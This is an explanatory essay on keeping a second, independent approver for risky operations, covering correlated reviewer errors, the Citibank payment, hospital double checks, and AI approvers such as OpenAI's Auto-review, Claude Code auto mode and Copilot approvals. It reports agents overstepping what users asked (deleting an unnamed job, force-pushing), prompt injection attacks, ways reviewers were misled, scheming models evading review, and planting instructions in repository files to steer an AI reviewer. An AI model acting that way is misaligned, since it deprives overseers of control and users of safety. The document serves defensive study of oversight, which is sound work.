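ContextNest applies this rule in the API layer, the part of the server that receives requests to change a document's status. If the server had no check of its own, hiding the "approve" button from the author on a web page wouldn't stop an agent from sending the approval request directly. Checking each status change on the server blocks self-approval whether the request comes from the web page, a command-line tool or an agent. In Asha's company, the approval service should likewise refuse to store an approval from her or either of her agents, whichever program sends it.

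The specification records only one author for each version, so a colleague who wrote half the text could approve it. It also leaves the identity of agents to future work. An author's second agent could approve the author's work if it had a separate account with the Reviewer role, because the rule compares principals but doesn't check who controls them. The server doesn't apply the rule in the default "ungoverned" mode, which approves new documents automatically and is meant for people who work alone. Other software that reads the same files doesn't have to enforce the rule either.

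Sulpovar and colleagues tested how reliably their system retrieves current documents, but they report no test of the separation rule. They explain where to put the check but don't say how many bad approvals it would prevent.

### Small teams, rare experts, night work and favours

The most common objection to barring self-approval is that a company with only one engineer may have nobody else to ask. Approval from someone who can't judge the change, such as the office manager, would only produce a misleading record. The engineer can at least make actions easier to undo, as Asha did with the holding table, and wait before running them. GitHub's deployment timer can delay a deployment by anywhere from one minute to 30 days. An outside contractor can review the riskiest actions beforehand and a sample of the others each month.

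The record should then state plainly that no second party approved the action. Documentation from TYPO3, a content management system, describes a related label for approvals of AI runs, shown beside the approver's identity in each run's history. The design note calls it "a readout, not a control" because it doesn't block anything. Such a label helps a later reviewer find self-approvals. Neither the label nor the delay stops a dishonest engineer, and the delay probably won't correct an engineer's misunderstanding of the task.

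Even a large company may have only one person who understands the old billing system. If that person wrote the change, any other approver will know less. A less expert approver can still check the target, the number of records, the time of the run and whether a restore has worked. The expert can also rehearse the change on a copy of the system while the approver compares the result with the expert's prediction. This catches many errors in what the change does, but it doesn't replace another expert's judgement of the method. It also gives little protection against an expert who wants to deceive the approver, because the approver may not know which questions to ask. Training a second expert takes longer but is the better remedy.

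Planned and unplanned night work need different arrangements. For planned work, Azure DevOps lets an approver defer an approval so that it takes effect at a set time. Chen could read the request at 4 p.m. and approve a run for 2 a.m. the next morning. Chen would not see what happened in between, so the approval would still need conditions on the number of rows and on new imports.

For unplanned problems, the company can approve a few narrow actions in advance, such as restarting a named service, and put a second person on call for everything else. The second person only has to judge the request and needn't be able to carry out the repair. Advance approval can't establish whether a particular fault is the one the action was meant for. If nobody answers and waiting would be dangerous, the engineer needs an emergency override. The action is then reviewed only afterward, when it may already have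 done harm.

In Entra, a request to activate a role expires if nobody approves it within 24 hours, and administrators can't change that limit. But an outage may need an answer in ten minutes, so an emergency role needs several approvers who are awake at different times. Having more approvers doesn't add a second opinion, because the first to respond decides the request.

That arrangement also makes favours easier. If Asha and Ben always approve each other's requests without much thought, every approval passes the formal test, because neither controls the other. Asha can message Ben before anyone else sees her request. The company can have a program choose the approver at random from everyone qualified and independent. It can also look for pairs who approve each other unusually often.

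Suppose Asha makes 50 requests and has five possible approvers, including Ben. With random assignment, Ben should get about 10 of the requests. If he approved 45 under the old arrangement, someone should ask why, although there may be an innocent reason, such as the two working on the same system. The program also has to keep the same approver when Asha withdraws and resubmits a request. Otherwise she could keep resubmitting it until she got Ben, which would take five attempts on average.

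Assigning approvers at random makes it harder for two people to privately arrange to approve each other's requests. It gives no protection if everyone in the group approves everyone else's requests as a courtesy, and it can't work in a team of two. In either case, someone outside the group needs to approve the most dangerous actions and review a sample of the rest afterward. The sample will miss some bad approvals, and finding one afterward can't undo the action it allowed.

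## Getting an independent judgement from the second person

Chen controls neither Asha nor her agent, so Chen counts as a separate party but may still not make a separate judgement. If Asha writes "this removes the 1.8 million expired records, as agreed" and Chen only checks that the request mentions 1.8 million, only Asha has considered whether the number is right, even though the record shows two names.

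This can happen without dishonesty. Chen may be working from the same wrong figure as Asha, or may hesitate to contradict someone senior. Each may also assume the other has checked, and a long queue leaves little time to find out.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *p* of bad requests, and a request goes ahead only if both approve it. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if knowing that one reviewer missed a request is no help in predicting whether the other did, and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is

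*p² + r·p(1−p)*.

The first term is the share both would miss by coincidence, and the other is the extra share they miss because their errors go together. With *p* = 0.2, a single reviewer misses 200 of 1,000 bad requests. Adding another reviewer has these results:

| Correlation *r* | Bad requests both miss | Caught by the other reviewer, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 |
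| 1 | 200 | 0 |

A third reviewer would reduce the 40 to 8 if all three made unrelated errors, but would catch none of them if all three always made the same errors.

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but people may take less care when they know somebody else is checking, an effect psychologists call social loafing. If it raised each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 45%, two reviewers with unrelated errors would let through about 200 bad requests, as many as one careful reviewer working alone.

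*Redundant Automation Monitoring* found roughly this in an experiment on monitoring an automated system. People who shared the task and expected no individual feedback cross-checked less than people working alone, and found 25% fewer failures. Even their combined results were no better than one person's. The effect may also occur when the colleague is not human. Reynolds (2023), in *Robotic helpers leave humans switched off*, describes research that found social loafing among people working with a robot.

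### Three approvals at Citibank

In August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a payment of about $894 million that should have been about $7.8 million. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan explained in a February 2021 opinion what each of them thought the payment screen meant.

Citibank handled payments on a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company. As part of a restructuring, it had to send the lenders interest, while most of the loan wasn't due for another three years, according to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). To do this in the bank's software, Flexcube, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to a "wash account" inside the bank.

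Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to agree to the payment. An employee of the contractor Wipro in India entered it, a Wipro colleague checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval.

The screen had separate fields labelled principal, front and fund. Citibank's manual said to enter the wash account in all three to keep the principal inside the bank. The first employee entered it only in the principal field. All three people believed that was enough, so the other two saw what they expected on the screen. The manager replied that it looked good and that the principal was going to the wash account.

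Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, without stating the amount, and required confirmation to continue. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning fit the payment they intended, and the checker continued.

Citibank sent the lenders about 115 times the intended amount, almost all of it the bank's own money. When staff noticed the next day, the manager, still believing they had filled in the screen correctly, at first reported that Flexcube's wash account feature was broken.

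Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022, and Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's docket for *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

The three approvers' errors of this kind were almost perfectly correlated. The manager might well have caught a mistyped account number, but he shared the others' belief about the fields, and another approver with the same training would probably have agreed too. Looking up the instructions in the manual would have exposed the mistake, as would a program that calculated and displayed the total amount of money that would leave the bank.

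Citibank's case came to court because the procedure failed, and we can't tell from the case how many errors the procedure had stopped. Hospitals have studied that question directly.

### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse gives away part of the answer, for example by asking, "This is 5 millilitres, isn't it?"

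Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research published up to October 2018 and found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors. Of the 13 studies they found, they rated only three as good, and none of the 13 measured harm to patients. One of the three recorded only whether nurses followed the procedure. Another covered 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, where the odds of an error were less than half as high with a double check. Nobody assigned the checks at random, so the nurses who double-checked may also have been more careful in other ways.

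The remaining good study, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018), was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. Of those told to double-check, 33% noticed a wrong dose and 100% noticed a wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% of those told to single-check. Koyama and colleagues count this trial as showing no significant association, but a trial this small could easily miss a real effect. It also used a different drug for each group, so some of the difference may come from nurses being more careful with insulin.

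A larger study examined a children's hospital in Sydney that made independent checks compulsory. In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records. Errors included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy.

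The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did one for 36 (1%), a primed check for 3,296, and an incomplete check or none for 231. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without, and double checking showed no significant benefit after adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and conditions. The hospital's policy described the independent check step by step, so vague wording doesn't explain why nurses rarely did it.

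Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital didn't require it. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Nurses may check more carefully when they have doubts, although those who asked for a check may have differed in other ways. The study included too few independent checks to show much about how well they work, but it does show that a hospital can have two names on nearly every record without any measurable benefit.

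A later trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), tested checks that really were independent. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals did simulated medicine rounds with planted errors. They caught 66.3% of the errors when checking alone and 77.7% with an independent double check, which took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

The joint-miss formula helps in judging the size of that gain. Two nurses who each missed 33.7% of errors independently would together miss about 11%. The pairs missed 22%, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.5. This assumes that an error counted as caught if either nurse caught it, and that each nurse was as careful in a pair as alone. The second assumption is doubtful, because nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker of a pair, and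 did no better overall with double checks. Experienced nurses improved from catching 63.2% of errors alone to 82.5% in pairs. The 0.5 therefore probably reflects both shared mistakes and reduced effort.

Hiding the first person's answer seems to help maintain effort. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search medical-style images for rare targets. When the second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' marks, neither group showed signs of loafing. Second inspectors who could see the marks spent significantly less time searching. They also raised fewer false alarms than the first inspectors did. Pairs found more targets than people working alone either way, so a check that isn't blind can still be useful.

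Other evidence is more favourable to double checks. In a randomised trial in emergency departments, systematic cross-checking between doctors reduced adverse events, according to ACEP Now's *Cross checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events*, though 2 Minute Medicine noted that the reduction was mainly in near misses. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* collects studies with widely varying detection rates, including one in which independent checks caught 95% of errors.

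These results don't transfer directly to software. A nurse gives many similar doses in a shift, while Chen may approve one large deletion a month. But engineers, who have no training in independent checks, probably won't do them more reliably than nurses whose hospital required them.

### Rank, trust and lack of time

Koyama and colleagues report that a junior nurse may not correct a senior nurse's error, and Douglass and colleagues saw this happen in their simulation. Even without pressure, the checker usually knows whose work it is and may check it less carefully if that person has a good reputation. In software, the requester is often the engineer who built the system, so doubting the request can feel presumptuous.

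People also rely on earlier checks. A nurse in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* said repeating a check seemed pointless because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That reasoning is often correct, so the habit can last for years. An approver who has seen the same monthly deletion go well eleven times has a similar reason to skim the twelfth, even if the company has imported new customers since the last one.

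*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse available all made double checks less likely. Nurses also skipped them when the risk seemed low. Checks done under pressure can also miss errors. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still have been corrected when the nurses reached the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the error but didn't notice it.

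Telling approvers to be more careful is therefore unlikely to help much. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping the requirement for higher-risk situations and providing the staff, time and tools to meet it.

### A procedure for the approver

An approver can reduce the correlation by forming a view before reading the requester's. For each elevated action, the approver should:

1. *Read the actual effect.* Start with the text a program has generated from the action, before the title, the requester's summary or anyone else's approval.
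2. *Establish one decisive fact alone.* Choose a fact that would probably look different if the request were wrong, and compute it or look it up without using the requester's answer.
3. *State what would justify refusal.* Write this down before seeing the result, with a number if possible.
4. *Read the requester's case.* Compare it with the effect and the fact, then approve, refuse or ask a question.

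What matters most is which fact the second person checks. For Citibank's payment, it was the total that would leave the bank, and for Atlassian's deletion, it was whether the identifiers referred to apps or whole sites. Rerunning the requester's query is a poor check because a query with the wrong date column returns the same wrong number whoever runs it. A different source, such as another system's records, is less likely to contain the same mistake.

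A specific question also works better than a general instruction to check. In a simulation that ECRI lists, nurses caught 80% of wrong-patient errors with a checklist that told them to verify the patient's identity, and 15% with one that didn't mention it. The company can write questions for its common actions, though a fixed list will miss new kinds of fault.

Stating the grounds for refusal in advance makes it harder to explain away a surprising result. Almost any number can look reasonable after a confident explanation. If Chen has already written "refuse if the total is above 2 million", a total of 2.6 million has to be discussed at least.

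The approver still needs to read the requester's case before deciding, because it may explain an action that looks odd, and an approver who never read it would refuse many good requests. To enforce the order of the steps, the approval page can hide the case until the approver has saved the answers to steps 2 and 3. The evidence for this procedure is indirect. It comes from research on independent checks and specific checklists, and none of the studies above tested the four steps together or on software approvals.

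### Making refusal easy

An approver shouldn't depend on the requester for pay, promotion or future work. If a director asks for a deletion, the company should choose an approver who is outside that director's reporting line and has the authority to refuse. Hiding the requester's name until step 4 slightly reduces the influence of their reputation, but in a small team the approver can guess who it is.

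Refusing is often more work than approving. An approver who clicks "approve" is finished, while one who refuses may have to write an explanation, attend a meeting and take the blame for a late release. The company can make refusing the easier choice. Approval should require the saved fact and the grounds for refusal, while "not yet" should need one click and a short reason, such as "I don't understand this number". The requester then has to resolve the doubt, and the approver doesn't have to prove that the action is dangerous.

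Managers can undermine independent judgement without meaning to. If they rank approvers by speed, or ask for a justification only when somebody refuses, people will learn to approve. A refusal also has to stay attached to the request so that any later approver sees it.

Some refusals will be wrong, and the delay will be a problem for the requester even if it doesn't affect the approver. An approver who refuses everything is also useless. The company should therefore review unnecessary refusals as well as bad approvals, without penalising anyone for a single case.

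### Test requests with known faults

Because most requests are sound, approvers can go for months without seeing one they should refuse. Cymek describes the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for something rare often miss it when it appears. Airports counter this by inserting fake threat images among the baggage X-rays.

A company can do the same with test requests. Someone outside the approving group prepares a realistic request with one serious fault, such as a retention period of 4 months instead of 24, and puts it in the normal queue. Approvers should know that tests exist but not which requests are tests. The executor must hold a list of the tests and refuse to run them, since an approver may well approve one.

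Each approver should then learn their own result. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who expected individual feedback performed about as well as those working alone, and having two people gave an advantage. The experiment tested feedback on a monitoring task, so it supports individual feedback more directly than it supports planted requests.

The results also give rough values for the formula. If two approvers separately judge the same 100 faulty requests, each misses 20 and both miss the same 12, then *r* is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5. Small samples give much less precise estimates. An approver who misses 4 of 20 tests has a measured miss rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%.

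At twelve requests a day, one test a week would be about one request in sixty and would provide around 50 results a year. Each test takes up the approver's time, and carelessly designed tests will contain faults that are easy to recognise. Designers should copy real incidents and near misses, and include harmless requests that look unusual, so that an approver can't get a perfect score by refusing anything odd.

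### Chen's thirteen minutes

Chen answered the deletion request within thirteen minutes. With a prepared query, that is enough time for the procedure.

Chen first reads the generated text, which gives the cutoff date as 20 October 2024. Asha's explanation and Ben's approval are still hidden.

Chen's decision depends on how many of those customers have placed an order since that date. Chen can count them by matching the list of selected customers against the ordering system, which the script doesn't use. Former customers should have no recent orders, so Chen writes "refuse if there are any" and then runs the count.

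If the answer is 41,000, Chen clicks "not yet" and doesn't need to know whether the cause is a mistyped retention period or an import of active customers. If the answer is zero, Chen opens Asha's case, reads the dry run, the practice restore report and the legal team's list, and then approves.

A count of zero can still be misleading. People on the legal team's list may have no recent orders, so the condition that excludes them is still needed. The count could also be zero for active customers if an import gave them new customer numbers in one system but not the other, because their orders would then match nobody.

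Chen could guard against that by opening a few accounts chosen at random. If 60,000 of 1,860,000 selected records belonged to active customers, a random sample of 20 would have a 48% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 70 accounts, too many to read properly in thirteen minutes.

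## Using an AI system as the approver

Chen spent up to thirteen minutes on one request. Nobody can do that for every command a coding agent tries to run, so software companies now offer automated approvers. An automated approver is an AI model or classifier that allows or refuses an action without a person deciding. (A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, here "allow" and "block".) Automated approvers answer in seconds and work at night. Whether one can replace a second person depends on what it permits, what information it receives and who controls its instructions.

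### Three current designs

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files it can change and which networks it can reach. Normally the user has to agree before the agent does anything outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a second agent takes the user's place:

1. The main agent works inside the sandbox, where permitted commands run without review.
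2. When it needs to cross the boundary, for example to edit a file elsewhere, it submits a request.
3. A separate Codex agent receives the exact action, the user's messages, the main agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their results. It can look things up for itself, but rarely does.
4. The reviewer allows or denies the action and gives a reason.
5. After a denial, the main agent has to find a materially safer route or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end its turn.

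A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement for Claude Code, without a sandbox at its centre:

1. Reading files, searching, and editing files inside the project need no review.
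2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier.
3. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations and the results its tools returned.
4. A fast first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower pass reasons through the same material.
5. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

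The default rules block production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and switching off logs, among other things. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An update on 22 October announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans.

GitHub's option, added in September 2026, concerns code review:

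1. An administrator turns on Copilot approvals and can limit them to certain file paths.
2. Someone requests a review from Copilot, or a repository rule triggers one. It usually takes less than 30 seconds.
3. Copilot comments on the code and posts an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment alone doesn't count towards merging.
4. With the option on, Copilot can also submit an approval, which GitHub counts "the same way a teammate's approval would".
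5. If anyone pushes new commits, GitHub cancels the approval.

| Design | What its decision permits | When that amounts to a live operation |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | One tool call outside the sandbox | When the call itself changes a live system |
| Auto mode | One tool call that isn't on the list of safe ones | When the call itself changes a live system |
| Copilot approvals | A merge | When merging starts a deployment |

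Each of these products can end up granting operational approval, though none was built around it. If Asha's agent has a credential for the production database, allowing one tool call is enough to delete 1.8 million rows.

### Checking the action against the requester's wishes

Auto-review and auto mode mainly compare an action with what the user asked for, which is a sensible way to catch an agent that goes too far. In Anthropic's example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this because the user never named that job and it might belong to someone else.

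The test works less well for Asha's deletion. OpenAI's reviewer approves some risky actions if the user has explicitly requested them. Suppose Asha tells her agent to delete all customer records older than 24 months from production. Her request is clear and the command matches it, so an automated approver might well allow it, even though the data belongs to Chen. The reviewer would have good reason to object if the agent had chosen 4 months by itself, but if Asha had typed 4, the command would match her request.

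The automated approver checks whether Asha's agent is following her instructions. This protects Asha from the agent, but it protects Chen only if the action also breaks one of the general rules.

Even the narrower question of what the user permitted is difficult. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which its agent had tried to do more than an employee wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly labelled it as something the user had consented to. For example, after a user said "clean up the PR", the agent proposed a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt. People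 make the same mistake when they take Ben's code review as permission to run the script.

### What OpenAI measured

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) published OpenAI's figures in April, a week after the release. In its illustration from internal use, the sandbox allowed 9,280 of 10,000 actions and left 720 for the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

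Those numbers measure how much interruption the reviewer saves. They are weak evidence of safety, because approving 99% of requests is right only if 99% are harmless. OpenAI's real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so the safety tests used synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeagerness cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations.

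The reviewer did better against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. It denied 99.3% of attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. Still, a company worried about deletions would want that category reported separately.

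OpenAI also warns against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and OpenAI doesn't expect this kind of system to be as certain as a fixed rule. People also shouldn't rely on it to stop a scheming model, meaning one that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless or act inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

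The gap inside the sandbox can also let honest mistakes through. Asha's agent can write a faulty deletion script there without review by the second agent. If a scheduled job on another machine later runs the script, Codex has no boundary request to review.

### Anthropic's comparison with people

Anthropic compared its classifier with the people it replaces. It reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so that rate doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which suggests that people want to avoid the prompts.

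For the main study, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran even if the tester did.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the command, and subtraction gives the other figures.

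| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' errors were nearly unrelated to the classifier's. Both missed the same 110 commands, and about 100 would be expected by chance. But requiring both to approve a command would have stopped only six more than auto mode did by itself, because the testers caught almost nothing.

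Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed level. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even at the start.

This is good evidence that a classifier beats people who click through prompts during their own work, but much weaker evidence about Chen. The testers were approving actions in their own sessions, not acting as a second party. They had no live data to lose, and each decision was one of many. Chen would get a single request, with a generated description of the effect and a fact to check independently.

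People may also take larger decisions more seriously. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some users surely reject plans because they want a different design, so the gap doesn't measure how well users spot danger.

Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison. It doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In its earlier test on 10,000 tool calls by employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless ones, which suggests it wasn't blocking everything.

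Anthropic's analysis of real use also favored auto mode, but its results are harder to interpret. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also weren't assigned to a mode at random, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

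Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without any permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop, and the test is better evidence about the models than about their approvers. With full access, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so Auto-review and the sandbox together seem to have prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

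### Same model, same maker

Separating the approver from the agent has some value even when both use the same model. Training rewards the agent for finishing the user's task, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that this creates pressure to treat an approval as another obstacle. An approver with only one job isn't under that pressure. OpenAI can also test and change the approver without changing the agent.

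A separate role doesn't remove shared blind spots, though. If a model writes a script that uses the wrong date column because it misunderstands what the column means, a second copy of the model may accept the script for the same reason. A miss rate measured on synthetic cases could then understate how often the approver misses the agent's real mistakes. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of the real overeager actions. This is consistent with the worry, but the two sets contained different kinds of action, so the difference may have other explanations.

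Research on language models gives a more direct reason to expect correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Using an approver from a different company should therefore reduce shared errors somewhat, but it would not make the two models' errors statistically independent.

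Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors became more similar as models improved. Models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, which extended findings from 2024 that a model tends to favour its own output. Neither paper tested an approver deciding whether to allow a command, and both used models that companies have since replaced, so their results can't be used to set *r* in the joint-miss formula. A company would have to estimate *r* with its own faulty test requests.

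Organisations can't switch the models that Copilot uses for code review. GitHub chooses the mix, which may include models that the organisation hasn't enabled elsewhere.

### The same context

An automated approver can also make the same errors as the agent because of the information it receives. OpenAI's reviewer reads the main agent's visible messages. If a message says "these records are all expired, as agreed", the reviewer starts from the agent's conclusion, much like a nurse in a primed check.

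Anthropic removes such messages so that the agent can't argue its way past the classifier. When it left in both the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions. This is one of the few direct tests of the idea that an approver should judge an action before reading the case for it, but it used Anthropic's own small dataset and didn't separate the effects of the two kinds of material.

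The drawback of removing tool results is that Anthropic's classifier would judge Asha's deletion without the number 1.8 million, which comes from a dry run. OpenAI's reviewer might see the number, along with the agent's account of it. For an elevated action, it would be better to give the approver text that a program generates from the action, with a fresh row count, and leave out the agent's explanation.

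### The same instructions

GitHub's reviewer takes many of its instructions from files in the repository, which might tell it to follow a security checklist or pay special attention to the payments code. Until July 2026, it read these files from the base branch, the shared version that the pull request would change. It now reads them from the head branch, which holds the author's proposed changes (GitHub, 2026). GitHub made the change so that teams could try out new instructions before merging them.

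This is a serious weakness in an approver. Asha could add a line to the instruction file saying that bulk deletions in this project are intentional and need no comment, and Copilot would read that line while reviewing the same pull request. Under the test for self-approval, Asha would then be behind both the author and the approver, so Copilot's approval couldn't count as independent. Copilot might still object to the script, depending on how the model weighed her instruction.

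The files can also spread an honest mistake. Copilot's reviewer and other coding agents may read the same AGENTS.md, a file of standing guidance for AI tools. If it wrongly says a date column records each customer's latest order, a coding agent may use that column to select inactive customers, and the reviewer may find the choice correct. Citibank's three approvers failed in a similar way because they all held the same wrong belief about the payment screen.

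GitHub advises organisations to require human review of changes to agent instructions, skills and configuration files. An administrator can support this by excluding those files from the paths Copilot may approve, and by naming people as their code owners, whose approval GitHub can require. The workflow files that set up the AI reviewer's environment need the same protection. By default, GitHub uses one setup file for both the coding agent and the AI reviewer.

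### Whether Copilot can approve Copilot's work

When someone asks Copilot for a pull request, another reviewer has to approve it, but GitHub doesn't say whether Copilot can be that reviewer. Since August 2026, Copilot has given a full review to pull requests from GitHub's coding agent when a rule automatically requests one. If Copilot approvals are enabled, they count like a teammate's.

Together, these descriptions don't rule out a case where Asha asks Copilot for the deletion script, Copilot approves it, and Asha merges it without anyone else having looked at it. GitHub may prevent this in practice. An administrator should test whether it does in an empty repository before turning approvals on, and meanwhile require a human code owner to approve anything important.

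Copilot can also become an author when a person applies a fix it suggested in review, or has the coding agent commit that fix to the same pull request. If Copilot then reviews the new version, it is reviewing a change it proposed. A human reviewer who did this would lose their independence, and it seems right to treat Copilot the same way.

Approval can also cover files that the reviewer never read. GitHub excludes some files from Copilot's review, including those such as package.json that list a program's outside software. Adding one line to such a file can bring in a malicious package. GitHub doesn't explain how the exclusion affects an approval of the whole pull request, so these files belong on the list of files that only people can approve.

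Cursor has chosen to let its approval agent approve pull requests from its own coding agent, so one company can supply the author, the checker and the approver of a change. In *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, Reid_Greer complained that the approval agent was refusing these pull requests. Cursor's bug checker had passed the change without leaving a comment, which the approval agent required. Cursor changed the behaviour and asked whether clean pull requests from its coding agent were now being approved automatically.

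The same pull request had no result from Cursor's security agent, and the approval agent marked that check as skipped. Under Wu and colleagues' standard, the missing result would matter if Cursor's rules required the security check, but the approval agent had found no policy file in the repository.

Another user in the thread suggested a cruder safeguard, a script that compares the changed file paths with a list of sensitive ones. The script can't assess whether a change is sound, but it is useful for determining when a person has to be involved, because it flags every change to a listed path, including database changes that might seem too minor to mention.

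### The case for automation and the case for a person

Supporters of automated approval can point out that, when approval is manual, users approve nearly everything, switch the prompts off, or write rules broad enough to allow any command. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command that starts with "python". When someone approves an action without reading it, the record of their approval mostly helps the company assign blame. A classifier that catches nine in ten dangerous commands is a large improvement on this.

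The argument against using a model as the approver is that it lacks the authority to approve. Chen's record reads, "I permit this run and accept the loss of these records." A model can't meaningfully accept a loss on the company's behalf, because it isn't responsible for the data and nobody can discipline it or hold it to its answer. In its advice on agents, GitHub assigns responsibility to people. The person who started the agent is co-author and first-line reviewer, and whoever approves the pull request shares responsibility for the result. If Copilot gives the only other approval, no second person shares that responsibility.

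Some organisations keep that second person. The UK's Ministry of Justice tells its developers that Copilot doesn't replace human code review, security review or responsibility for code quality. Until recently, Copilot also worked this way, and Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* still describes its role as advisory, with people giving the final sign-off.

Part of the dispute is about which users the classifier should be compared with, as Anthropic acknowledges. A 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for someone who has switched off all the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for someone who checks each action carefully. The damage a miss can do also matters. Suppose agents propose 100 dangerous commands in a year. At the average rates in Anthropic's study, users would let about 86 through and the classifier about 11. If each one takes an hour to undo, the classifier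 saves 75 hours of repairs. If each one could destroy the only copy of the customer database, 11 is far too many, and the company shouldn't rely on either users or the classifier to stop them.

Better classifiers would settle that part of the dispute. If the miss rate fell to one in a thousand, automated approval would make sense for many more actions. But Chen's authority doesn't depend on the miss rate. Even if a perfect reviewer identified exactly which records a script would delete, someone would still have to decide whether the company is willing to lose them.

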